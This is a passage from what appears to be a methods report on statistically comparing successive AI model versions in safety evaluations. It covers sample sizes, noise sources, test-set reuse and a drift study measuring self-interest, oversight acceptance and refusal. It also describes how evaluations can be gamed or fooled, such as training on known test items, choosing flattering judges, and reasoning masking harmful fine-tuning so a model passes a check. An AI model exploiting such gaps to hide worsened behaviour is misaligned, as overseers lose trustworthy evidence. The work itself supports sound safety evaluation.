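For propensities, it seems best to test against both the last version and the best earlier one, since a developer has little reason to accept a model that is more willing to do harm. For dangerous capabilities, a fixed early version soon stops being a useful reference because developers expect every new model to exceed it, so evaluations have to rely mainly on the threshold. The European Commission's conditions for a safe reference model offer some protection against long chains of comparisons, because a model cleared only by comparison apparently can't become the next reference.

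The developer should keep the fixed reference model's weights and the software around them, so that evaluators can rerun it alongside each new model. Stored scores are a weaker substitute, because a change in the grader or tools would look like a change in the model. If the developer must retire the reference model completely, the evaluator can first test it against a newer version and use that version as a link. The difference between a future model and the retired one is then the sum of two measured differences. If these come from separate samples, their variances add, so each comparison needs twice as many items for the same overall precision. Any worsening found in the first comparison should count against the margin in the second.

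A reference can also saturate the test by completing every simulated attack. No later model can then score worse, so every later model passes. The evaluator then needs harder tasks, and should run the reference on them before using them to judge a new model. A reference that refuses every harmful request is less of a problem, because any worsening still shows up.

### Many evaluations, checkpoints and versions

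A developer may run dozens of evaluations on each model and use a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms. Whether the correction makes a release decision safer depends on what the developer does when a result is significant.

Suppose the evaluator blocks a release if any of 20 evaluations shows a significant worsening. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level of each test from 5% to 0.25%, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. An uncorrected test detects a true worsening of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time, but a corrected test detects it only 41% of the time. The correction therefore reduces false alarms but makes it much easier to miss a model that is worse in one area. The no-detected-harm rule that Zhang and colleagues studied has the same weakness.

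The alternative is to require the new model to pass a non-inferiority test on every evaluation, which needs no correction for multiple testing. But each added test makes a false alarm more likely. If the 20 tests are independent and each has 80% power, an unchanged model passes all of them only about 1% of the time. To clear it 80% of the time, each test needs 98.9% power, which takes about 2.5 times as many items. Evaluators can reduce this burden by choosing a few decisive evaluations in advance. They shouldn't simply repeat a failed test, because a second attempt nearly doubles the chance of false clearance.

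Developers also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If a developer tests ten checkpoints and releases any that passes, the model has ten chances to be cleared by luck. When all ten are worse by exactly the margin and the tests are independent, at least one passes 40% of the time. A Bonferroni correction does guard against false clearance here by lowering the error rate to 0.5% per checkpoint, but it raises the number of items needed from 696 to about 1,300.

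Comparing every version with every other requires even more tests. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four models with identical true scores on 400 shared questions. The six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false alarm in 19% of trials, and a Bonferroni correction cut this to 4%.

He proposes analysing all the models together with a mixed model. For model m on question i in subject c,

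score = overall average + effect of model m + effect of subject c + effect of question i + noise.

The model effects are fixed quantities to estimate, while the subject and question effects are random draws from a wider population. The evaluator first tests whether any of the models differ and, if so, compares pairs with a correction for multiple comparisons.

Mandujano Reyes applied this to six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, not safety. The models' accuracy ranged from 24% to 29%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in ordinary paired tests, but only three did after correction. When he fitted a mixed model without the question effect, the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points. Including the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired tests. One of the three pairs was then no longer significant, with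 a p-value of 0.0034 against a cut-off of 0.0033.

The method's subject and question effects are the same for every model, so they cancel when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's, leaving only independent noise. The standard error therefore doesn't grow, as it should, when a new model has become worse on a few families of attacks and stayed the same on the rest. Miller's paired clustered formula does allow for this, but to do so with this method, an evaluator would need to add a random effect for each combination of model and family. Someone tracking successive versions rarely needs all 15 pairs, since only five include the newest model.

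### Checking results as they arrive

Evaluators often watch results come in and stop once the answer looks clear. With an ordinary test, this raises the error rate, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated an auditor who wants to show that a rate is below 2% and recalculates an ordinary 95% upper bound after every five results. When the true rate was exactly 2%, the auditor wrongly declared success 33% of the time instead of 5%.

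An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate whenever the evaluator looks and whatever the reason for stopping. It works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis, which here is that the true rate is at least ε:

1. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a rate q, lower than ε, to bet on.
2. After each result, the evaluator multiplies the stake by q/ε if the unwanted outcome occurred and by (1 − q)/(1 − ε) if it didn't.
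3. If the running product ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis.

If the true rate is exactly ε, the average multiplier is ε × q/ε + (1 − ε) × (1 − q)/(1 − ε) = q + 1 − q = 1. The bets are then fair, and they lose money on average if the true rate is above ε. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and has no favourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. This limit applies to the whole test, so checking the results often does not raise the chance above 1 in 20. Wald's sequential test uses the same kind of product but also stops at a lower limit.

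The choice of q affects only how long the test takes. Betting everything on q = 0 clears a 2% limit after 149 clean results, but a single unwanted outcome permanently reduces the stake to zero. Usama and Qadir put half the stake on zero and spread the rest over nine rates between 0.2% and 1.8%. Their test needs 172 clean results, but some of the stake remains after an occasional bad one. With a true rate of 1%, it took a median of 1,070 results. A fixed plan with 80% power would need just under 1,000, so being able to stop at any time adds little to the length of the test here.

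The guarantee still assumes independent results, so an evaluator can't treat 50 variants of one attack as 50 separate bets.

### Certificates for updates

Three papers from 2026 apply these ideas to deciding whether to replace a model with an updated one. They address different questions, and only one measured anything close to a safety outcome.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that only cases on which two models give different answers can contribute to the difference between their error rates. The difference can therefore be no larger than the share of cases on which they disagree, which an evaluator can measure by running both models on ordinary traffic, without anyone labelling the correct answers. If the upper bound on that share is below the margin, the update passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and the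 evaluator weights each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of selection. Anytime-valid intervals let the evaluator stop as soon as the answer is clear.

He tested the method on 785 pairs of old and updated models, of which 70 were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and the rest were simple classifiers. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of harmless updates passed without labels. Updates that disagreed too much with the old model to pass this way needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled cases whether or not the models disagreed on them. The method detected 98.6% of updates deliberately made worse by 2 points or more in the main experiment and raised no false alarms.

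The tasks were classification problems, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and none had a safety outcome. The method requires that the error depend only on the model's answer and the correct label, which excludes chat responses scored by a judge. This seriously restricts its use in safety work. Two models rarely refuse or comply in identical words, so someone has to judge both responses before knowing whether they agree, and most of the saving in labelling disappears. The method could still suit evaluations with discrete choices, such as which tool an agent calls. The evaluator must also choose which cases to label without knowing their outcomes, because labelling a case after a user complained about it, for example, would bias the estimate.

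Balachandran extends the guarantee to a series of updates by dividing one error budget among them, for example in proportion to 1/k² for the k-th update. A total budget of 5% gives at least a 95% chance that no verdict in the series is wrong. This limits only wrong verdicts, so it does not rule out bio-creep, although Balachandran says it does. Ten updates can each be correctly judged to be within a 1-point tolerance and still add up to a worsening of almost 10 points. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the decline came from correct comparisons.

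Usama and Qadir ask whether an update changed the model's behaviour only where the developer intended. Before training, the developer defines the region of inputs where behaviour is meant to change, called a declared change envelope, and commits to it by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the definition. After training, an auditor runs both models on inputs outside the region and counts how often their decisions differ, which they call leakage. The auditor does not need to know the correct answers, but the inputs must be independent draws from the traffic and must not have influenced the update.

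Ordinary fine-tuning often changed models' decisions on subjects it wasn't meant to affect. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions changed 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an average score would have hidden the changes. None of the ordinary updates made with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computation, could be shown to change less than 5% of decisions on other subjects. Most updates could be shown to meet that limit after the researchers added a training term that kept the new model's answers on unlabelled prompts close to the old model's. Showing this usually took a few hundred to a few thousand samples.

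They also applied four successive updates to each of two models. With the extra training term, the final models differed from the originals on 4.3% and 5.8% of decisions outside the declared regions. The upper bounds from the four steps summed to 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the final models directly with the originals gave upper bounds of 5.2% and 6.8%. This supports keeping an early version for direct comparison, because summing the bounds also adds up the uncertainty from every step.

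The paper's safety test is small, with only 720 unsafe prompts. The medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of refusal decisions, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% when the researchers reran the unchanged model. They did not issue a certificate for refusals, and the extra training term made no measurable difference. Refusals can also change in either direction, so leakage sets an upper limit on how much safety worsened but doesn't show that it worsened at all. The researchers could not certify any update for open-ended chat, because even rerunning the unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 11% to 21% of responses.

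*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) deals with a problem that arises earlier, when a developer tries many possible updates and picks the one that scores best. That update's score is partly luck. Sunaryono's rule splits the data into three parts, chooses an update on two of them and scores it on the third, then rotates the parts and pools the results. It accepts the update only if the 5th percentile of the gain, estimated by resampling the pooled results 20,000 times, is above 0.5 points. The rule requires evidence of improvement, so it is stricter than a non-inferiority test.

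Across five collections of prediction tasks, if a developer accepted every update that showed a positive gain, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates would bring no improvement on held-out data. With the BRIDGE rule, the figure was 0% to 1.7%. Other rules that used separate data for choosing and judging updates also did well, at 0% to 3.0%, so the separation probably matters more than the details of the rule. The tasks used tabular data, including 12 clinical prediction problems, and did not involve language models or harmful behaviour. The formal error limit applies to an average over many tasks, so it gives less assurance about one important release.

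### Reusing a test set

Using the same items for every version makes comparisons easy, but developers learn from the results. In the extreme case, a developer who has seen the test's 200 harmful requests trains the next model to refuse only those. The model then passes any test on them, and no statistical correction can recover its result on new requests.

A test set can influence later versions even if the evaluator never reveals its items. If the evaluator uses the items to decide which candidate to release, and the developer builds the next version from that candidate, the next version depends partly on which items happened to be in the test set. Usama and Qadir therefore allow reuse without a penalty only if no training or release decision depended on the test set. Otherwise, the evaluator needs fresh data or a much stricter error rate. With K candidates at each step, they divide the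 error rate for step t by Kᵗ to cover every sequence of releases that could have led to that step.

The correction becomes demanding but not impossible. With four candidates per step and a total error rate of 5% divided over an unlimited series, each test at the fifth step has to use an error rate of about one in a million. A candidate with no unwanted changes then needs 676 clean results, instead of 149, to show that its rate of unwanted changes is below 2%. Candidates with some unwanted changes need more results. The correction covers only what the developer could learn from the release decisions themselves.

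Balachandran is less strict, saying that the guarantee for a series of audits holds even if they share data, because adding up error rates doesn't require independence. That's true, but each error rate must also be correct, and it may not be if earlier results on the same items helped select the model. Usama and Qadir's stricter condition therefore seems right. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each proposed update only on data collected after the manufacturer submits it.

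An AI evaluator can do something similar by writing new items for each major release, or by holding back a reserve of items and using part of it each time. Scores on new items can't be compared with old scores, so the evaluator also has to run the reference versions on the new items. This is another reason to keep those versions available.

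## How much noise has been measured in published evaluations

Every sample-size formula above needs V, the variance that one item contributes to the comparison, and most of the examples used invented values for it. An evaluator can't measure V directly until both models have taken the test, and by then it is too late to choose the number of items, so the next best source is data on other models.

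*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), by Card, Henderson and colleagues, found that underpowered experiments were common in language processing research. On several tasks in GLUE, then a popular benchmark, most comparisons with the best existing systems had too few test items. Underpowered experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a similar 2018 warning about deep reinforcement learning, where variation between repeated trials made reported improvements hard to interpret. These papers showed that noise was a problem, but planning an evaluation also requires knowing how large the noise is.

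### The variance of a paired comparison

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed millions of item-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Its all-pairs paired method calculates the paired standard error for every pair of models on a test and plots it against accuracy. Wang left out pairs that differed by more than five standard errors because those differences are already clear.

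In theory, the plot could have shown no pattern. Two nearly identical models can have a tiny paired variance, while two equally accurate models that succeed on different items have a large one. In practice, the variance depended mostly on accuracy, and a simple rule described it well:

V = Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p)

Here p is the accuracy of one of the two models. Separate samples would give a V of about 2p(1 − p), so pairing roughly halves the number of items needed. If the rule holds for harmful answers, a 10% rate gives a V of 0.09, and the non-inferiority test with a 4-point margin needs 348 items instead of the 696 needed with separate samples.

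Wang explains the rule by assuming that both models have the same probability u of succeeding on a given item, and that u varies across items according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so the models nearly always succeed on some items and nearly always fail on others. On each item, each model's result has variance u(1 − u), and the difference between them has variance 2u(1 − u). The average of u(1 − u) across items is p(1 − p)/2, so the variance of the difference averages p(1 − p). Wang found that the distribution fitted the measured success rates well.

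An evaluator can check the rule before testing a new model by counting the requests on which the predecessor and the version before it disagree. This takes a few minutes if the evaluator has item-level results for both. Under the rule, with one run per item, two models with harm rates near 10% should disagree on about 9% of requests.

### Runs often vary more than items

Wang also found that, in a paired comparison, variation between runs of the same item usually contributes more noise than the choice of items. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, he had about 1,000 answers to each problem from each model. The standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from the runs. Miller's invented example, once corrected, has a ratio of exactly one half, so it is fairly realistic.

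When runs are the main source of noise, averaging several of them helps a great deal. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
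| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

These figures are rounded, and the 12 points are closer to 11 before rounding. They are thresholds for significance, so the minimum detectable difference is 1.4 times as large, or about 3 to 6 points in the last row. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of about ±7 points on this test. By that method, two models had to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant, and Wang notes that many of the published differences were smaller.

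His other main example uses SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix 500 real software problems. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one appeared to stay ahead throughout. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the two. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which rose to 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. The choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much standard error as the runs.

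Two models that share a starting checkpoint are unusually similar, so successive releases will probably not do as well. Averaging over checkpoints also evaluates training methods, whereas a release decision concerns a single checkpoint.

The benefit of repeated runs depends heavily on this ratio. For 200 independent items, a harm rate of 10% and V = 0.09, the minimum detectable differences in percentage points are:

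| Standard error from items, relative to runs | 1 run per item | 4 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth (as in the SWE-bench example) | 5.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| One half (roughly as on MATH500) | 5.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Double (nearly deterministic models) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Refusals may be closer to the bottom row. In Usama and Qadir's small safety test, rerunning the same model changed at most 1% of its refusal decisions. If that is typical, evaluators testing refusals should spend money on new requests, while those testing coding agents may do better with repeated runs.

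Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its deliberate randomness, does not necessarily reduce the total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but runs were the larger source at 0.8 and items were the larger source at 0.2. Repeating runs could therefore remove less of the noise at the lower temperature, because repetition does not reduce the noise from items.

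### Where the rule fails

Wang lists several exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models near chance level have a variance V closer to 2p(1 − p), because a guesser is equally likely to succeed on every item, which leaves no shared variation in difficulty for pairing to remove. The same could be true of some unwanted behaviours. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of runs whatever the task, V is 0.18 and pairing does not reduce it.

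Two SWE-bench results from SWE-Fixer also did not fit the curve, because SWE-Fixer applied a fixed filter instead of generating a fresh answer. Llama models run with the vLLM software were more deterministic than expected, which Wang attributes to faulty settings. The total noise also departed from the rule for models that reasoned step by step at a low temperature. Most importantly for safety work, all of his data come from tests of correctness, and he did not correct for families of related items.

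Average success rates can also mislead because they don't show how successes are spread across problems. Wang imagines one model that succeeds on 10% of attempts at every problem, and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average, but someone who can recognise a correct answer and keep trying will solve every problem with the first model and only half with the second. Attackers can often do this, so a model with a lower average success rate is not always safer.

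Wang warns evaluators running a pilot against estimating the variance between runs from overall scores on a few repeats of the test. It is far better to calculate the variance separately for each item and average the results. In his simulation with 100 items and five runs, the variance of the estimate from overall scores was about 500 times that of the per-item estimate. He also warns that the per-item method assumes luck on one item is unrelated to luck on another, so it would miss a server fault that affected a whole session.

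He also warns that averaging a few runs per item leaves some run-to-run noise, which the evaluator has to subtract when estimating the variation between items. With five runs per problem on MATH500, uncorrected estimates of the paired item variance were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

### Graders and prompts

A score might change with a different judge or a differently worded prompt, and an evaluator who uses only one of each can't detect this by adding items. Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures this source of error by varying the prompts and the judges, which are language models that grade the answers. The paper divides the variance among items, prompts, judges, repeated runs and their interactions, then projects how much each possible change to the design would reduce the variance.

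In Messing's applications to safety and to political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. (An earlier version of the abstract gave 40–60%.) The safety application used AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, which funded Messing's salary for the work. His projections for that application suggest that averaging over several judges would reduce the variance more than any other single change, followed by adding items.

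When an evaluation uses only one judge and one prompt, more data can make its confidence intervals less reliable. Messing had three judges grade 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, using five versions of the prompt. With one judge and one prompt, nominal 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 pairs. At 2,000 pairs, they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for that one judge and prompt.

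Messing's factor of two to three applies to the standard error of a single model's score, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every comparison with a predecessor. Errors that affect both models equally cancel from the difference, but a judge's tendency to favour one model does not, and Messing acknowledges that his method does not yet capture that interaction. The right factor for a difference is probably smaller, but his figures are not enough to determine how much smaller.

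Prompt variance also depends on which prompts the researcher counts as reasonable. In an analysis of MMLU, Messing excluded a prompt that did not tell models to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance in the estimate.

Developers can also exploit this kind of noise. If a developer tries K versions and reports the best, the expected gain is the average maximum of K random draws times the standard deviation of the noise. For 27 attempts, with as many votes as a new model typically has, Messing projected a gain of 41 points on Arena's rating scale with one judge and one prompt, but 7 points after averaging over three judges and five prompts. A developer could similarly choose the most flattering setup for a safety comparison, so the evaluator should fix the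 judges and prompts in advance.

### What statistical models add

Keller and colleagues tested their statistical approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

For performance on the wider population of questions, the paper's mixed models gave estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals, as long as the models' extra assumptions held. For performance on the exact questions tested, the common formula, the standard deviation divided by √n, gave intervals much wider than necessary. A valid method that doesn't use a regression model avoids this extra width.

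The analysis also estimated how difficult each question was for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST reports only a weak relationship between these estimates and the question writers' own difficulty ratings. The predecessor model's results are therefore a better basis than the writers' ratings for choosing questions of intermediate difficulty.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a Bayesian version of this approach called HiBayES. It represents every level of the data, from repeated runs of an item through subdomains and domains to models. The institute argues that conventional methods overfit evaluation data and ignore uncertainty at some of these levels, so they can overstate or understate what a model can do. HiBayES is intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where normal approximations are unreliable.

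A hierarchical model copes with small samples by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall average. In a simple normal version, the estimate moves from the overall average towards the group's own result by a fraction

F / (F + W/m)

where F is the variance between groups, W the variance within a group, and m the number of items in the group. Suppose the overall harm rate is 10%, F is 0.01 and W is 0.09. If a model complies with three of five requests in one family, its raw rate is 60%, but the hierarchical estimate is only 28%. With 30 of 50, the estimate would be 52%.

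This is sensible when the family is like the others and the model's poor result was due to chance. If the family contains a new jailbreak that works unusually well, the estimate greatly understates the problem until more data arrive. The Bayesian method also requires prior distributions, which affect the estimate most when data are scarce. For a release decision, it seems best to report the raw counts as well, especially when the model has done badly on a small family.

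### Long tasks and agents

The two-level structure carries over to agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats an evaluation as a random choice of task followed by a random sequence of actions. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging that the sizes of the variances carry over too, at least for ordinary coding tasks.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models, each with two scaffolds. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, which implies a standard error of at least 2.1 points for the difference between two single runs. Wang's rule gives a total standard error of no more than 2.2 points with 500 tasks, so nearly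 all of the noise seems to come from variation between runs, as Wang found.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) allows a more direct check. One agent attempted its 107 planning and optimisation problems three times each. It solved 14 every time and another 33 only some of the time, for an average success rate of 27%. The average variance between runs was 0.103, close to the 0.099 that Wang's Beta model predicts. The model fitted less well in the hardest group of 34 tasks, where the variance was 0.098 and the prediction 0.059. This is a small sample from one agent, but the poorer fit on hard tasks matters because dangerous-capability tasks tend to be hard.

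One plausible reason long tasks are noisier is that each decision gives the agent another chance to make an early mistake that later steps depend on. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents do office work in commercial software, scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications. In one expense-reimbursement task, an agent earned 19 of 28 points in one run and none in another.

An agent can also score low because it finished a run without making a genuine attempt, for example by using the wrong specialist model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which analysed 2,160 runs of each task, therefore analyses whether a run was a genuine attempt separately from how well the genuine attempts scored. Safety evaluators have a particular reason to do the same, because a broken tool can make a new model look less dangerous than its predecessor.

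The software around the model adds noise that more tasks can't remove. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, covering 17 models and six harnesses (scaffolds). Models' scores with particular harnesses deviated from what the model and harness would predict separately, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If each model is tested with one harness and the claim is about harnesses in general, the difference between two models has a standard error of at least 4.9 points, so the minimum detectable difference is about 14 points even with unlimited tasks. This limit doesn't apply if the claim is only about the one harness that the developer will release.

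Planners should be careful about taking a variance from a published error bar. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard's intervals cover only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and Wang and Messing criticise them for leaving out variation from the choice of tasks. The published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's intervals, which allow for variation in tasks and harnesses, separate none.

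Wang argues that ordinary statistical standards apply to small agentic tests once models solve some of the tasks and fail others. Some people defend these tests because nobody solves a very hard task by luck. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, since one solution to an important open problem would be convincing by itself. But a model will usually fail such a problem, and the evaluator then learns almost nothing. Similarly, the first successful self-replication in a safety test would be important without a significance test, but a change from 12 successes to 15 would need one.

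Repeating the development process adds further variation. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studied methods by which agents improve their own instructions and software. It evaluated each resulting artifact 8 or 16 times, then subtracted the evaluation noise from the variance between artifacts. The resulting estimate was negative, meaning no detectable variation beyond noise, for only 9 of 117 configurations. If repeated development had always produced equally good artifacts, about half of the estimates should have been negative. Wang found a less consistent pattern in models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than expected by chance on one question-answering test and less common than expected on another.

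None of these agentic studies counted harmful outcomes, so their variances are only starting values for a safety evaluation. At a harm rate of 10%, a planner could use V = 0.09, from Wang's rule, as an optimistic value and V = 0.18, which assumes pairing does not reduce the variance, as a cautious one. A 4-point margin then requires 348 to 696 independent items, before any allowance for families. Running the predecessor and an older version on a few dozen of the planned tasks, several times each, would help show which value of V is closer.

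## Experiments in which the true change was known

An evaluator who compares two released models cannot tell from the result whether the method worked, because nobody knows the true difference. The server may have behaved differently on the two days, or the grader may have favoured one model's style. The evaluator can look for such faults by testing the method on comparisons where the true change is known. A same-model control compares two independent samples from one unchanged model, so the true difference is zero and any significant result is a false alarm. To check power, the evaluator can train a model on a set amount of harmful data and see whether the method detects the change. This check is less exact because the evaluator does not know how many points the model's score for bad behaviour should rise.

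### Thirty questions, six wordings and a range of doses

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made both checks on two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no such phase. He measured three propensities:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task does not need (30 questions, called stems).
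- **Oversight acceptance:** whether the model accepts being stopped or modified (30 stems).
- **Harmful requests:** whether the model refuses 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

Another language model wrote six paraphrases of each stem in the first two tests, giving each test 180 items in families of six. Each version of each model answered every item twice, and a separate model classified the answers, counting hedged or conditional ones as misaligned. Kaplan compared versions item by item and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole stems 10,000 times to account for the families.

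To create changes of known strength, he fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions. The 0% version was trained only on correct answers and the 100% version only on subtly harmful ones. For the versions in between, he replaced a set share of the correct answers with harmful answers to the same questions. All versions received the same amount of training.

Kaplan compared each dose with the 0% version instead of the original model, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data are harmless. After training on correct advice alone, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the original model's for Llama and 31 points lower for Qwen without reasoning, though he had not planned these comparisons. If he had used the original models as the reference, he would have blamed the harmful advice for changes that any medical fine-tuning might cause.

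### What a same-model control can and cannot show

Kaplan compared the two samples from each of 40 combinations of model, training and settings. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons on self-interest, the number expected by chance, in one on oversight, and in none on harmful requests. Two false alarms in 40 would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 10%, so the self-interest result alone is weak evidence that the rate is 5%. Pooling the three tests gives 3 false alarms in 120, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the rate.

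A single same-model control is much less informative. It has about the same standard error as the comparison it is meant to check, so it can miss a bias almost as large as the comparison's minimum detectable difference. Its spread is also only a lower limit on the noise in a real comparison, because the true difference is zero on every item and so adds no variation between items.

The two samples should also be as far apart in time and equipment as the samples in the real comparison. A same-model control failed when Kaplan ran the original Qwen on a later server instance, where its self-interest answers were 2.8 points worse than on the first, with an interval of 0.3 to 5.6 points. A control run entirely within one session would have missed this difference. The difference nearly vanished when he set aside replies that took no position, such as those that misunderstood the question, so it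 may have come from how the classifier handled those replies.

The method comes from Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), an earlier study of techniques that make models cheaper to run. That study included a second control, which used speculative decoding to detect software faults. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes words and the full model accepts or rejects them. Under the standard rejection rule, the answers have the same distribution as the full model's own, apart from rounding, so any difference in quality suggests a fault in the code. During development, this control exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

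Kaplan also sampled the unmodified model twice for every prompt and compared each altered version with the average of the two. With only one reference sample, if the unmodified model happens to give a poor answer, every altered version looks better on that prompt. The correlation between the altered versions' scores on the same prompt was 0.49 with one reference sample and 0.12 with two. An evaluator who tests several checkpoints against one predecessor has the same problem and can reduce it with little extra computation by running the predecessor twice.

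### Where the noise came from

In the fine-tuning study, the grader accounted for 2–16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. The models' own randomness accounted for 73–96%, and the rest came from real differences that varied between questions. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision much more than a better grader would. But he measured the grader's share by having it score the same replies twice, so a mistake it made both times would not count toward that share. Messing's larger estimates came from changing the judge and the prompt, which Kaplan's procedure does not do.

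The shares also describe single pairs of answers, whereas the final average includes 12 pairs per stem (six wordings, two runs each). Averaging those pairs removes much of the randomness but none of the variation between stems. The design effect was 0.9 where Kaplan found no detectable change and 3.0 where the change was largest. At 0.9, extra runs are about as useful as extra stems. With a design effect of 3.0, 360 pairs of answers provide only as much information as 120 independent pairs, and even unlimited wordings and runs of the same 30 stems would reduce the variance by only about a quarter. A planner who takes the design effect from a same-model control will tend to underestimate the number of stems needed to detect a real change.

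The minimum detectable difference ranged from about 3 to 23 points. These are some of the comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no change:

| Comparison | Self-interest (points) | Oversight (points) | Harmful requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful vs 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful vs 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 0% vs original | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
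| Llama, 0% vs original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The self-interest test was most precise for Qwen with reasoning because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for chance variation. Qwen without reasoning gave it about 85% of the time, and Llama 63%. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change in those two cases would take 50 to 140 stems. The harmful-request test had only 35 requests. By the square-root rule, reducing its largest minimum detectable difference from 23 points to 4 would take about 1,200.

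### The change that reasoning hid

With reasoning switched on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until it made up almost all of the data. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the dose rose. The table shows how much worse each version's self-interest answers were than those of the matching 0% version:

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on (points) | Qwen, reasoning off (points) | Llama (points) |
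|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | – |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

At 75% harmful data, the 95% interval with reasoning on ran from −1.4 to +3.2 points, so the change was not detectable. The one-sided upper bound was 2.9 points, so the model would have passed a non-inferiority test with a 4-point margin. With reasoning off, the model was between 21 and 40 points worse. When Kaplan asked medical questions that were not in the training data, it gave harmful answers to 2% of them with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

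A ceiling explains part of the gap, because reasoning made every version more aligned and left less room for differences. If the harmful data had changed the log-odds of an aligned answer by the same amount in both settings, the 30-point change would have shrunk to about 12 points with reasoning on. The observed change was far smaller, at 1.2 points, so reasoning must have had some further effect. In a separate experiment, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced the change from 21 points to 5. Readings of the model's internal activations also suggest that the training had taken effect. At 75% harmful data, the reading for power-seeking had reached 71% of its full shift. But those readings moved about twice as far when Kaplan trained the model on correct advice alone, so by themselves they are poor evidence of harm.

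The result also depended on how unfinished answers were handled. When Qwen used up its allowance of 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. Even the 0% version ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of items. In the experiment that instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a change of 4.4 points was detectable at the 75% dose. Discarding unfinished runs may remove some of the worst ones.

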